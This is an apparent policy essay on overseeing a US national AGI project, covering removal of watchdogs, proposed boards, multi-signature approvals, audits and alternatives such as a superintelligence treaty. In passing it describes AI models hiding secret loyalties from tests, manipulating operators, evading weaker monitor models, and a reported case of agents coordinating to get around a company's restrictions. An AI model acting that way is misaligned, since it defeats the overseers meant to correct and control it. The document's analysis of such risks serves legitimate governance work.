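Harris and Harris admit that the security their plan requires conflicts with the checks needed to prevent abuse. Checks slow decisions down and need informed people to operate them, while security requires speed and a small group who know about the major decisions. They expect the problem to be worst if the project succeeds, because a few people would then control the most powerful technology ever built, with the group kept small partly for security reasons. Automated research could shrink the group further. One researcher told them that at OpenAI it might eventually include only the company's president, Greg Brockman.

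A hypothetical example shows how much oversight a project could lose by restricting access to protect its weights. Suppose that each person with full access has a 1% chance of passing the weights to spies and a 2% chance of reporting an abuse, all independently. With 150 such people, the chance of theft is 78% and the chance of exposure is 95%. Cutting the group to 20 lowers the chance of theft to 18% and the chance of exposure to 33%. RAND's experts disagreed about cuts of roughly this kind, and some insisted that weights could not be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens.

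The people who could expose an abuse needn't be the same people who could steal the weights, though the example assumes they are. An inspector who can read every instruction officials give the AI, but can't copy the model, makes exposure more likely without adding much to the risk of theft. RAND makes a related point about productivity, that people can work with a model through restricted software without having access to the weights.

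Secrecy about the project's existence would achieve even less. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that a data centre for superintelligence would use too much energy to hide from China. The secrets worth keeping are mainly the weights, the training methods and the details of the defences. Overseers most need to know who may give the AI orders and whether it is trained to put the law above the president, and China would gain much less from that information. A frank report on what the latest model can do is a harder case, because it would help Congress but might also convince China that it was time to sabotage the project.

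Harris and Harris think openness about oversight could help the US in a race, because other countries will have to choose sides and China can't credibly promise democratic control. They want the government to commit to as much transparency as it can. This is hard to reconcile with their demand for secrecy around major decisions, and they leave project designers to work out which decisions that covers.

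Officials can also be uninformed when nothing is classified. According to Harris and Harris, some frontier companies use their policy teams as a "smokescreen", so that officials receive information executives have already selected. Researchers who want to tell the government about their concerns say their employers don't allow it. Dozens of anonymous sources made this complaint. People in government said such things too, which makes the finding more believable than if it came only from disgruntled researchers, who would be expected to complain.

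A merger would keep this filter and could add another. The project's leaders could select what the White House heard, and the White House could select what Congress heard. When there are several companies, an official who suspects one of hiding something can at least ask its competitors what is technically possible. Harris and Harris want overseers to talk directly and constantly to the researchers, which would help most if they were not confined to separate compartments.

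### Whether anyone can oversee a secret programme

Supporters of a national AGI project can fairly reply that the US already oversees secret programmes, and that some overseers have been formidable. The Senate Intelligence Committee used the CIA's own records to write a study of about 6,700 pages on the agency's torture of detainees, which no outside journalist could have matched. The study concluded that the CIA had misled the White House, Congress and the public.

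But the CIA began that programme in 2002, most of the committee's members didn't learn of it until 2006, and the committee published a summary in December 2014. Such an investigation can establish what happened and deter future offenders, but it is too slow to stop an abuse of AI that takes a few weeks. Committees would do better to act before the work starts, when they can refuse money until officials explain whose orders the AI will follow. They would need technical staff with security clearances, which Rockefeller lacked.

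Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, are closer to the work. They have cleared staff and can demand documents, and the CIA's inspector general criticized the interrogation programme in a secret report in 2004. But they usually conduct long reviews. If an inspector spent a year examining a model while the project trained a much better one every six weeks, eight newer models would exist by the time the report came out. An inspector who watched the project continuously could keep up better, at least with the instructions people gave the AI.

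Inspectors general also depend on the president's tolerance. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. By then, a fast-moving AI project could have replaced its models several times.

Harris and Harris prefer nuclear command as a model because it has to reconcile secrecy, speed and democratic control. Nuclear specialists told them that the chain of command does not always begin with the president, since commanders have sometimes held authority to launch so that they could respond in time. A national AGI project could likewise let cyber operators make certain narrowly defined decisions immediately and send the rest to someone more accountable to voters.

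The comparison with nuclear weapons is even weaker for the decisions operators make. Someone in charge of a nuclear weapon decides little more than where to aim it and whether to launch. An AI's operators can request almost anything, and two officers who approve a request for software may have no idea what the software will do. Harris and Harris recognize this and ask how a project could check the instructions themselves, but they don't have an answer. They also worry that a persuasive AI might manipulate its operators, and suggest that nobody should question such a system alone.

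Requiring two people to approve an action would work best for a short list of rare acts, such as copying the weights or changing whose orders the AI obeys. Those acts remain recognizable however quickly the model improves, so the rule wouldn't go out of date. It would be a good defence against a rogue employee, and a fair one against a project leader whose colleagues were willing to refuse. It would do much less against a president. Officers in the nuclear chain of command, for example, check that a launch order is authentic, and if it is, their job is to carry it out.

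## Safeguards proposed for a national project

Most of the safeguards that researchers have proposed for a national AGI project are based on existing ones, such as nuclear regulators, inspectors general and missile launch procedures. This makes the proposals easier to judge, because the president and the courts have tested several of the existing safeguards since January 2025.

Each safeguard might fail if the president can dismiss or ignore the people who enforce it, or if those people can't see the AI system. It might also fail once the project is powerful, when AI does most of the work and much of the government depends on it.

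### Seven features for a safer project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features for an AGI project under direct government control, mainly to address accidents and misuse. She does not cover concentrated power, though she thinks it deserves serious consideration. It is therefore slightly unfair to test her design against a president who wants to abuse the project, but a project would probably rely on the same board, auditors and staff to stop both accidents and abuses.

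| Feature | What it would do | Who would run it | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Send news of dangerous capabilities upwards and let staff object | Technical teams and a review panel | Leaders who never hear bad news |
| Pause rules | Halt training in an emergency and require evidence of safety before each new stage | Staff or the president can start a pause; the board has the final say on staff pauses | Loss of control |
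| Board | Approve or refuse large training runs and new uses of AI in research | Civilian technical experts | Reckless development |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check the safety work and estimate the chance of catastrophe | A special inspector general and a separate risk team | Safety measures that only look effective |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Track China's progress and plan for emergencies, including a coup inside the project | An office separate from the developers, perhaps in the Defense Department | False alarms about rivals and improvised responses |
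| Treaty verification | Develop ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on AI | An Energy Department laboratory | A race that nobody can safely leave |
| Plan for automated research | Limit how far AI may speed up research and what it may decide | Safety teams, with the board's approval | Work too fast for people to supervise |

Hastings-Woodhouse would model the channel for urgent reports on CRITIC, a government system for sending time-critical intelligence. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Because a channel like this reports to the president and the project's leaders, it helps if they want to know about a danger but doesn't protect against the leaders themselves.

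The board is the most important safeguard against concentrated power. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes choosing its members much as the government chooses those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. That board has up to five experts, no more than three from one party, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Energy Department must respond to their recommendations but can reject them. Under the proposal, Congress would make the AGI board's decisions binding. Its members would also have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors, which is far more than most overseers have.

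Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. They would do this before and after the main training run, before using a model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that it may be impossible to write a convincing case for very advanced models in time, and concludes that the project should expect to pause.

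She wants the board to stick to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategy to others, partly to stop it from becoming too powerful itself. But if a president told a perfectly obedient AI to search tax records for material on opponents, the board might have no grounds to object, because the AI would be working correctly. The rule about access to new systems might help, since someone would first have to connect the AI to the tax records. Congress could also help by telling the board to consider deliberate abuse as well as accidents.

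### Whether the president could fire the board

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court took away most of the job security that Congress could have offered members of such a board. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law let him remove her only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent. It held that officials who use executive power must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to fire them at will.

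The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar agencies at will. Trump had already removed Christopher Hanson this way in June 2025 from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse calls perhaps the closest analogy for her board's authority.

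The Court counted issuing binding rules and deciding cases as executive power, but did not define where that power ends. A board that only gave advice would have a better claim to protection from removal than one that could forbid a training run. A president could therefore probably fire the members of Hastings-Woodhouse's board because of the same authority that makes it useful.

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her case continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The justices treated the central bank as a special case because of its history, which they traced to the first national banks, and a new AI board would have no such history.

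A democratic argument for the *Slaughter* ruling is that voters can remove a president but not a panel of AI experts with a veto over the government's most important project. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent warned that the ruling gives presidents "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" they are supposed to carry out. An AGI project could end up with experts whom voters can't remove or a president who defies the law.

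Congress can still make firing board members less useful to the president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that needs at least one vote from the minority party. Suppose the board has five members, three of them from the president's party, and the law requires four votes to approve a training run. If the president fires the two members who object, the remaining three can't approve anything until the Senate confirms replacements. But if the law instead requires four-fifths of the members present, those three can approve the run.

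Approvals would also have to expire after a few weeks. Otherwise a president could wait for the board to approve a run and then fire the members who might later stop it. These safeguards would not stop a president who tells the project to carry on without approval. Stopping the project would then require engineers to refuse, a court to act, or Congress to cut off the money. The rule also makes deadlock more likely, which would be a serious drawback if China were close behind.

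### Whistleblowers, auditors and the power to pause

Many government dissent channels only make sure that leaders hear an objection. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure, which also requires a resolution. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, would review the case. Objectors could appeal, and those who wanted to stay anonymous could have a representative speak for them.

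She would support this with stronger whistleblower laws. Contractors currently get protection if they report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for AI because experts disagree so much about the risks. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Those laws need someone to enforce them. The Office of Special Counsel investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. Trump fired its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. A judge ruled the firing illegal because the job requires independence from the president, as Fortune (2025) reported. An appeals court let the removal take effect a few days later, and Dellinger dropped the case.

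Inspectors general have also been a weak safeguard. Trump removed several during his first term, with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence. In 2022 Congress responded by requiring 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, according to Law & Crime. Trump gave neither when he fired a large group of them in January 2025. They included the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office might have overseen an AGI project run through defence contracts.

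The judge who found those dismissals unlawful refused to reinstate the inspectors because losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). She had also worried that the president could immediately put them on leave and then remove them again (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Storch v. Hegseth*). So even a president who obeyed the 2022 law would only have to give a month's warning. An administration can also weaken inspectors general without firing them. In 2025 the Trump administration put a hold on funding for the council that supports them (Newhouse, *Who watches the watchdogs?*, 2026).

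Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for AGI, who would have expertise that ordinary auditors lack. Congress created similar posts to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout. But a president who objected to the findings could probably remove this official too.

Under the right to pause, any worried member of the technical staff could stop a training run by asking one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. The employee might have to justify the pause within an hour, and more senior people would have to approve any extension. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production. This safeguard depends less on anyone's job security, because even if a president fired the employee afterwards, the run would already have stopped.

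Her proposal lets staff pause training runs. It would guard better against abuse if they could also stop the AI from carrying out a suspicious order. A spy or saboteur could misuse the power to pause, which is one reason she requires senior approval for long pauses. This power would also protect the public less as AI replaced the staff who hold it.

Ordinary civil servants may be harder to fire than the officials who supervise them. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law* that in October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that civil service law usurps the president's power. Furman wrote that accepting the argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system. But *Slaughter* has left the future of civil service protections uncertain, and they wouldn't cover engineers who work for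 a contractor.

### A chain of command for the AI

Harris and Harris propose a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, because they fear that one person at a computer could launch a crippling cyberattack or a mass persuasion campaign without anyone else approving it or even knowing. The project would have to set up this chain of command well before needing it.

Harris and Harris propose that several people independently approve each major decision. The project would also check instructions before the AI received them and test the people in the decision chain for signs of coercion or foreign influence. It would halt if it found a serious security breach, if controlling the AI looked too difficult, or if oversight was close to failing. Harris and Harris leave much of the detail to the project's designers, including how many signatures to require and which decisions count as major.

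Requiring several officials to approve an order protects less against abuse if the president can replace those who refuse. Suppose five officials must approve an abusive order, and each has an independent 70% chance of doing so. All five approve about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If the president can make one replacement per post, and each new official is equally likely to approve, the chance of approval at each post rises to 91% (1 − 0.3²), and the order succeeds about 62% of the time. With two replacements per post, it succeeds about 87% of the time.

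Richard Nixon did something similar in October 1973, when he wanted to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating Watergate. His attorney general refused and resigned, the deputy attorney general refused too, and the next official in line fired Cox. The public learned of the refusals that night, and the outcry led to a new prosecutor and an impeachment inquiry. In a classified project, a president might replace reluctant signatories without anyone outside noticing. A law could require the project to tell Congress whenever a signatory left, but Trump ignored a similar requirement for inspectors general.

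Reviewers can check instructions without seeing inside the model, but a single instruction can be misleading. Forethought points out that searching for software flaws is the first step in both repairing a system and attacking it, and that some abuses would show up only over many sessions. It wants the project to record how people use the AI, and reviewers to compare those records with each user's duties. Harris and Harris suggest digital chains of custody, which could help show whether anyone had altered the records.

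Harris and Harris also want overseers to have direct contact with the engineers. Overseers who can't interpret the system could then ask the engineers about it, at least while people still do the engineering. Engineers would be required, not just permitted, to report problems, and would be protected when they did.

### Splitting the work

Tom Davidson has suggested a way to get some of the safety benefits of a single project without giving it so much power. One closely monitored project would do pre-training, the first stage of training, and assess the resulting models for catastrophic risks. It could also do the further training needed for those assessments and for its own AI research agents, but nothing else. More than five companies would adapt the models, build products from them and compete to sell access.

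The project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices, favour its own products, or use its profits and its AI for lobbying. Only the project could increase the computing power used for pre-training, which would remove the domestic race that could lead American companies to cut corners. Each company would still check whether its own products were safe for their intended uses.

The president couldn't fire the companies' executives, and a newspaper or state government could buy AI from whichever company it trusted. Because the companies would work with the models every day, they might also notice tampering. This arrangement should reassure people worried mainly about exclusive access more than another oversight committee would.

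But every company would start from the same model. If the project built a secret loyalty into that model and it survived the companies' changes, it would end up in every product, and nobody would have an independent model of similar ability to compare against. A company that complained might also lose access to the model.

The project would keep its research agents too. If the agents sped up its work, the project could use a new model internally while the companies were still selling the previous one. With a new model every six weeks and a six-month delay before release, the companies would always be about four models behind. Congress could set a deadline for release, but a short one would leave less time for safety tests. Davidson acknowledges that researchers still need to work out whether anyone could reliably limit such a project's power.

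### Published rules, audits and shared access

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends starting with rules for the AI itself. Developers would publish these in a model spec, a document that sets out how they train the AI to behave. The AI would obey the law and refuse to help anyone get around the project's security or give an AI a secret loyalty. Government AI would not serve a political party's interests, and no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought also wants the armed forces to use AI from several independent projects, which would be impossible if there were only one.

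Companies could make some of these rules conditions of sale in their contracts with the government. Forethought sees this as a strong protection because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives this view mixed support, because Anthropic kept its limits but other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. A contractor running a national project would have more bargaining power as the only supplier, but if a government laboratory ran the project, there would be no such contract to enforce.

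A separate audit would look for secret loyalties, because a model could behave well in tests while hiding one. Auditors would examine the model's internal workings, its training data, and the code and its change history. With a single project, outsiders would know far less than the developers about how to hide a loyalty. If the project's own AI carried out the audit, it might have the same secret loyalty.

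One of the report's simpler ideas, which needs much less expertise, is for developers to compute a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training. The fingerprint is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Developers would store it in several safe places, and a court or committee could hold a copy. If an inspector later computed a different fingerprint, someone must have changed the weights. The method can't show that the original weights were clean, and the inspector would have to make sure that the file being checked was the one in use.

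Shared access would stop a president or project leader from being the only person with the best AI. Forethought proposes that who gets access should depend on what the AI can do. Several government bodies would oversee AI that designs weapons, but few people would use it. Employees and auditors would have AI that can do AI research, to help them detect sophisticated tampering. The public would usually get AI that is good at strategy. If that was too dangerous, the project would still share it with its board, auditors, every political party and foreign governments. A president could cut off the opposition's access, but the opposition would notice this immediately, while it might never learn that the AI's instructions had been changed.

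### AI for Congress and the courts

In *Liberty by Design*, the programmer Jordan Fisher (2025) argues that new laws alone couldn't control an executive branch with superintelligence. He wants Congress and the courts to use AI to expand their oversight, with people still in charge, and thinks the system should be strong enough to survive the election of a would-be tyrant.

Suppose a project's AI receives a million instructions a day and a trained reviewer can check 500. Congress would need 2,000 reviewers to read them all. If an AI system flagged one instruction in a thousand, two reviewers could check everything it flagged. The system would miss some abuses, but without it Congress would probably read only a small sample. Judges could use AI to test the government's technical claims, although they would still have to wait for someone to bring a case.

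Congress has a firm legal basis for creating its own AI inspectors. The *Slaughter* majority wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. One such agency is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and whose head the president can't fire. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress's inspectors could therefore investigate and publish their findings, but probably couldn't order the project to stop.

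Under the two rulings, the president can probably fire any overseer who has the power to halt the project, and an overseer whom the president cannot fire can only investigate and report. Congress could partly get around this by releasing the project's money in stages and voting on each stage after hearing from its own inspectors. That would work only while the project needed Congress's money, so it would help to ban the project from earning its own income, as Davidson and Hadshar suggested.

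Congress would also need AI from a supplier it could trust. If the national project were the only frontier developer, Congress would have to use the AI it was trying to inspect or an older model from before the merger. An older model might be good enough to find poorly hidden abuse in the records, but a much more capable AI could learn to write instructions that looked harmless to the older model.

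### Whether any design could hold

The table applies the three questions to the safeguards that might restrain a president or project leader. It leaves out treaty verification, which deals with foreign governments, and the crisis-planning office. That office could help against a rogue project leader, but it would answer to the president.

| Safeguard | Could the president dismiss or ignore the enforcers? | Would it work if they couldn't see the system? | Would it hold once the project was powerful? |
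|---|---|---|---|
| Board with a veto | Yes, though voting rules could make firing members less useful | No | Only if others enforced its refusals |
| Special inspector general | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Staff dissent and pauses | Yes, but perhaps only after a pause | No, but technical staff usually can see it | Less as AI replaced staff |
| Limits on automated research | Yes, through the board | No | Only if people could still measure the speed-up |
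| Several signatures | Yes, if the president chose the signatories | For simple acts, such as copying the weights | For those acts, if nobody could bypass the keys |
| Checks on instructions | Yes | Yes, with complete records | Only if the checkers had good AI |
| Split training | No, but the president could cut off the companies' supply | Partly, by testing the models they received | Until the project kept its best models |
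| Rules for the AI | Yes, unless a law or contract fixed the rules | No | Only if training and security enforced them |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Yes | No, except for fingerprint checks | Doubtful without independent experts |
| Shared access | Yes, but the people cut off would notice | Yes, since they could use the AI themselves | While the shared AI was nearly as good |
| AI for Congress and courts | The president couldn't dismiss them but could withhold records | No | While their AI was nearly as good |

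Davidson and Hadshar compared good and bad versions of each arrangement and argued that how projects are designed matters more than how many there are. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but still expects them to reduce the danger substantially. Removing them would often harm other powerful people, who might resist. Nobody yet knows who will control the best AI, so even powerful people have a reason to agree on limits now.

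Pessimists think no written safeguard can bind a project powerful enough to ignore it. Even without superhuman AI, Trump removed inspectors general in violation of a law that Congress had tightened just over two years earlier. Someone who controlled AGI could find weak points in every rule, persuade or threaten the people who enforced it, and act before a court could hear the case.

The disputes over removals are the strongest support for this pessimism when the watchdogs are inside the executive branch. They are weaker evidence about companies with their own copies of a model, or a Congress that controls the money, because the president can't fire either. How well the safeguards work also depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Courts and legislators will have time to notice abuses and respond if the project stays only slightly ahead of everyone else for years, but if it gets far ahead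 in a few months, even a well-designed board might have to rely on the project's good behaviour.

Both views are reasons to set the rules before the project starts. Before the project exists, either house of Congress can refuse to fund it until a safeguard becomes law. Once the project has its money, adding a safeguard over a president's veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in *Slaughter*, noting that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take back power it has given to agencies.

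## Alternatives to a single national project

Researchers and politicians have proposed several alternatives to putting American AGI development into one government project. Some would leave the work to companies, some would stop it, and others would share control among countries. The alternatives differ in who would hold power and how they would affect the race with China.

| Alternative | Who would hold the power | Effect on the race with China |
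|---|---|---|
| Several regulated companies | Company heads, limited by rivals and by a government that could seize a company | Little direct effect |
| Agreement not to build superintelligence | Whoever holds it now, plus inspectors | Would end the race if both sides trusted it |
| American ban before any agreement | A new federal department under the president | China could catch up or hold back too |
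| Deterrence by sabotage | Rival governments, each able to wreck the other's project | Slower, but with a risk of war |
| Coalition project | Mainly the US government, with allies able to block major decisions | A longer lead over a China that may feel more threatened |
| Companies with shareholders worldwide | Boards and large investors, under the host government's rules | Slightly less reason to race |

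### Several private companies

Aschenbrenner replies to people who prefer private companies that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. In their Forethought note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar describe how that might happen if AI improved very quickly. Whoever builds AGI must decide whose orders it ultimately obeys, and in a company that would by default be the chief executive or the board. The chief executive could outwit the board, make a deal with its members, or ignore them once the AI was powerful enough. Even if everyone followed the company's rules, the largest shareholders would gain political power without being elected.

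MacAskill and Hadshar still think a company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world. The government starts with far more force than the company, can monitor it, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. To rule, a chief executive would have to defeat the state, which a president already commands.

That protection works only if officials notice the danger in time, and Harris and Harris found that some companies filter what officials hear. Harris and Harris think power could also become concentrated under private ownership, since automated research could leave very few people in control of a company's AI.

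In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) concludes that the public should take AI companies away from their owners, using the Defense Production Act and paying them nothing. He calls this a question of sovereignty. Outsiders can't see into the laboratories, so they can't tell whether the companies are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating its power to raise money. He thinks people who might be doing either shouldn't control the technology.

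Some of Ackerman's evidence is unfair to the companies. He describes a draft bill Anthropic was promoting, which would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, but a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. His stronger point is that some researchers keep building AI that they think has a substantial chance of killing everyone.

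Ackerman's proposal to seize companies' AI under the Defense Production Act has legal and political problems. The act no longer lets presidents requisition property, and the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took. Ackerman also worries that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but a seizure would hand their AI to the president, who commands that security state. The public would gain control only if Congress or someone else could restrain the president's use of the AI.

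Critics of centralization would rather regulate several companies. Forethought expects competition to encourage some good behaviour, in addition to letting rivals check each other's power. Companies might publish safety research, for example, to look more responsible than their competitors. Merging them into one project might not end domestic racing, because teams inside the project could race each other. Regulation would have to address the dangers of competition, such as companies releasing models without proper testing.

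If regulated private companies develop AGI, company heads and the government could each resist the other. This arrangement spreads power more than a national project would, but it may not last. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the government to intervene if a private company gets to AGI first, which would still produce a government-led project, set up in a hurry and without allies. Supporters of regulated companies therefore need a plan for when a president decides that regulation is no longer enough.

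### How China might respond to a merger

A merger might lengthen the US lead over China by pooling the companies' chips, which would speed up development. A longer lead could also make the race safer, because if the US were two years ahead, it could stop for six months to study a dangerous model and still finish first. Davidson and Hadshar accept this reasoning in Forethought's paper on centralization, but they think China might respond by merging its own projects.

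Suppose American companies would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 48, so the US leads by 12 months. If a merger cut the American time by a quarter, to 27 months, and China did nothing, the lead would grow to 21 months. But if China also merged its projects and cut its time by a quarter, it would finish in 36 months and the American lead would shrink to 9. To keep its 12-month lead, the US would then have to cut its time by a third. Davidson and Hadshar add that China might be better at centralizing than the US.

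China could also try to slow the American project down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The project might lose time to bureaucracy or produce fewer new ideas than competing companies would. Davidson and Hadshar don't know what the net effect would be, but they guess that the race would intensify.

A national project might not use even a longer lead for safety, as Futerman warned in his reply to Aschenbrenner. A president who had persuaded Congress to fund it by warning that China was about to win would find it awkward to announce a six-month pause.

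Keeping the American companies separate would give China less reason to merge its own projects, though China could still race to catch up with them. If Chan is right that China isn't aiming for AGI, openly declaring an American project to beat China could prompt China to start racing.

### An agreement not to build superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that supporters of a race to build superintelligence should, on their own premises, want to avoid one. They accept two of those premises without defending them. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and the other is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

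The premise about military advantage holds only if AI improves very suddenly and can defeat nuclear deterrence. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress or step in to stop it, and a country that could still destroy American cities would not be at America's mercy.

But if superintelligence could do all that, an American project would threaten China's survival, and China would have good reason to stop the project before it was finished. China could attack data centres and chip factories with hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that the US wouldn't start a full nuclear war over a limited attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war. This is weak evidence of how real governments would act, because players in a game can start a war without anyone dying.

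They consider three ways the US might race without a serious risk of war. China might not have realized what superintelligence could do, but then the US would have no Chinese project to race against. The US might hide its project, but the data centres, energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might decide not to attack because it thought it could win the race, but that would require the race to be so close that the US had no time to spare for safety.

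Good security wouldn't solve the problem either. Keeping Chinese spies from stealing the research would stop the US from funding China's progress, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

A project that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but they argue that the military premise makes it more likely and more harmful. Sudden improvement would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on one model might fail on a much more capable one. A race would also pull researchers and computing power away from safety work. If the US lost control, it would face a system that could defeat its own armed forces.

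Even if the US kept control, a few people would command a system powerful enough to defeat China's military and any opposition at home. Katzke and Futerman agree that a democratic America would be a better dominant power than China, but they doubt that America would stay democratic, so winning the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. They think this is especially likely if a small group built the system quickly and secretly, with no public debate about whom it should obey.

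The premise about military advantage is probably the weakest. If AI improves gradually and nuclear deterrence survives, all three dangers shrink, but so does the case for a crash programme. The argument therefore works well against Aschenbrenner, but less well against someone who wants a national project for other reasons, such as better security or public control.

### Whether a state would rather win alone

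Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. People who see racing as dangerous but inevitable may be picturing a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did. The table uses Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers, where higher is better.

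| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **The US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the US gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, because winning alone still means risking war, an uncontrolled AI and a dictatorship at home. If China races, the US does better by racing too. There are therefore two stable outcomes: both countries hold back, or both race. Which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do.

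Holding back can be the better choice for the US even if it isn't certain that China will do the same. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the US on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if 10*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above one in nine, or about 11%. The exact figure comes from made-up payoffs, but in general, the worse a race would be for everyone, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

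All this depends on how much a country values winning alone. If the US valued it at 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of avoiding each of the three dangers, and so about a 51% chance of avoiding all of them (0.8³), and that failure is worth nothing. Racing for a victory worth 15 would then yield about 7.7 on average, less than the 10 from mutual restraint. Racing for a victory worth 25 would yield about 12.8, so the US would race.

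President Trump seems to see superintelligence mainly as a prize. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But a speech is not a reliable guide to what a government would accept in private talks, and Trump received China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington the same week.

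The payoff table also treats each country as one player with one set of interests. A president who wanted to escape oversight by the courts and Congress might count concentrated power as a benefit of winning, even though it would be a disaster for most Americans. Two leaders who thought that way could be in a prisoner's dilemma while their citizens were in a trust dilemma. Agreeing not to build superintelligence would be easier if other people in each country, such as legislators and generals, had a real say.

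### How countries could check an agreement

Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove that a country is complying can also reveal its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, and conclude that a treaty covering all military AI would probably fail because armies and businesses will use much of the same software.

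They are more hopeful about a treaty covering only superintelligence. Building it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, so each side could learn a lot without sending anyone inside. The treaty could also rely on whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices on the chips that report how the chips are used. Countries could keep their military AI in separate buildings so that inspectors wouldn't see it.

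Compliance with the treaty would be difficult to verify because satellite images can show a data centre but not what is being trained there. Frontier companies build their most capable models for ordinary customers, and the same computers could be used to train a model that exceeded the treaty's limit. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training across many smaller sites or needed less computing power.

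They don't think enforcing the treaty would require threats of airstrikes, because each side would already fear the war that a race could cause. That seems optimistic for a treaty that has to last many years. A single leader who doubted the danger, or thought an adviser had found a safe shortcut, could decide to race.

A working treaty would do more than any other alternative to keep both presidents and chief executives from controlling superintelligence. It would leave the distribution of power roughly as it is, though someone would still control the most capable AI the treaty allowed.

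### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed that the US prohibit superintelligence without waiting for other countries. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy it and lists no exception for the government. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. A company that broke the law could be dissolved, and a person could get up to 20 years in prison.

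The bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This includes what most people call AGI, so the bill would apparently ban a national AGI project as well as private ones. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government.

The sponsors of a proposed ban on artificial superintelligence point to cases in which companies lost control of their systems. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to stop or delay development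 if their safeguards couldn't keep up, but have done little to honour those promises.

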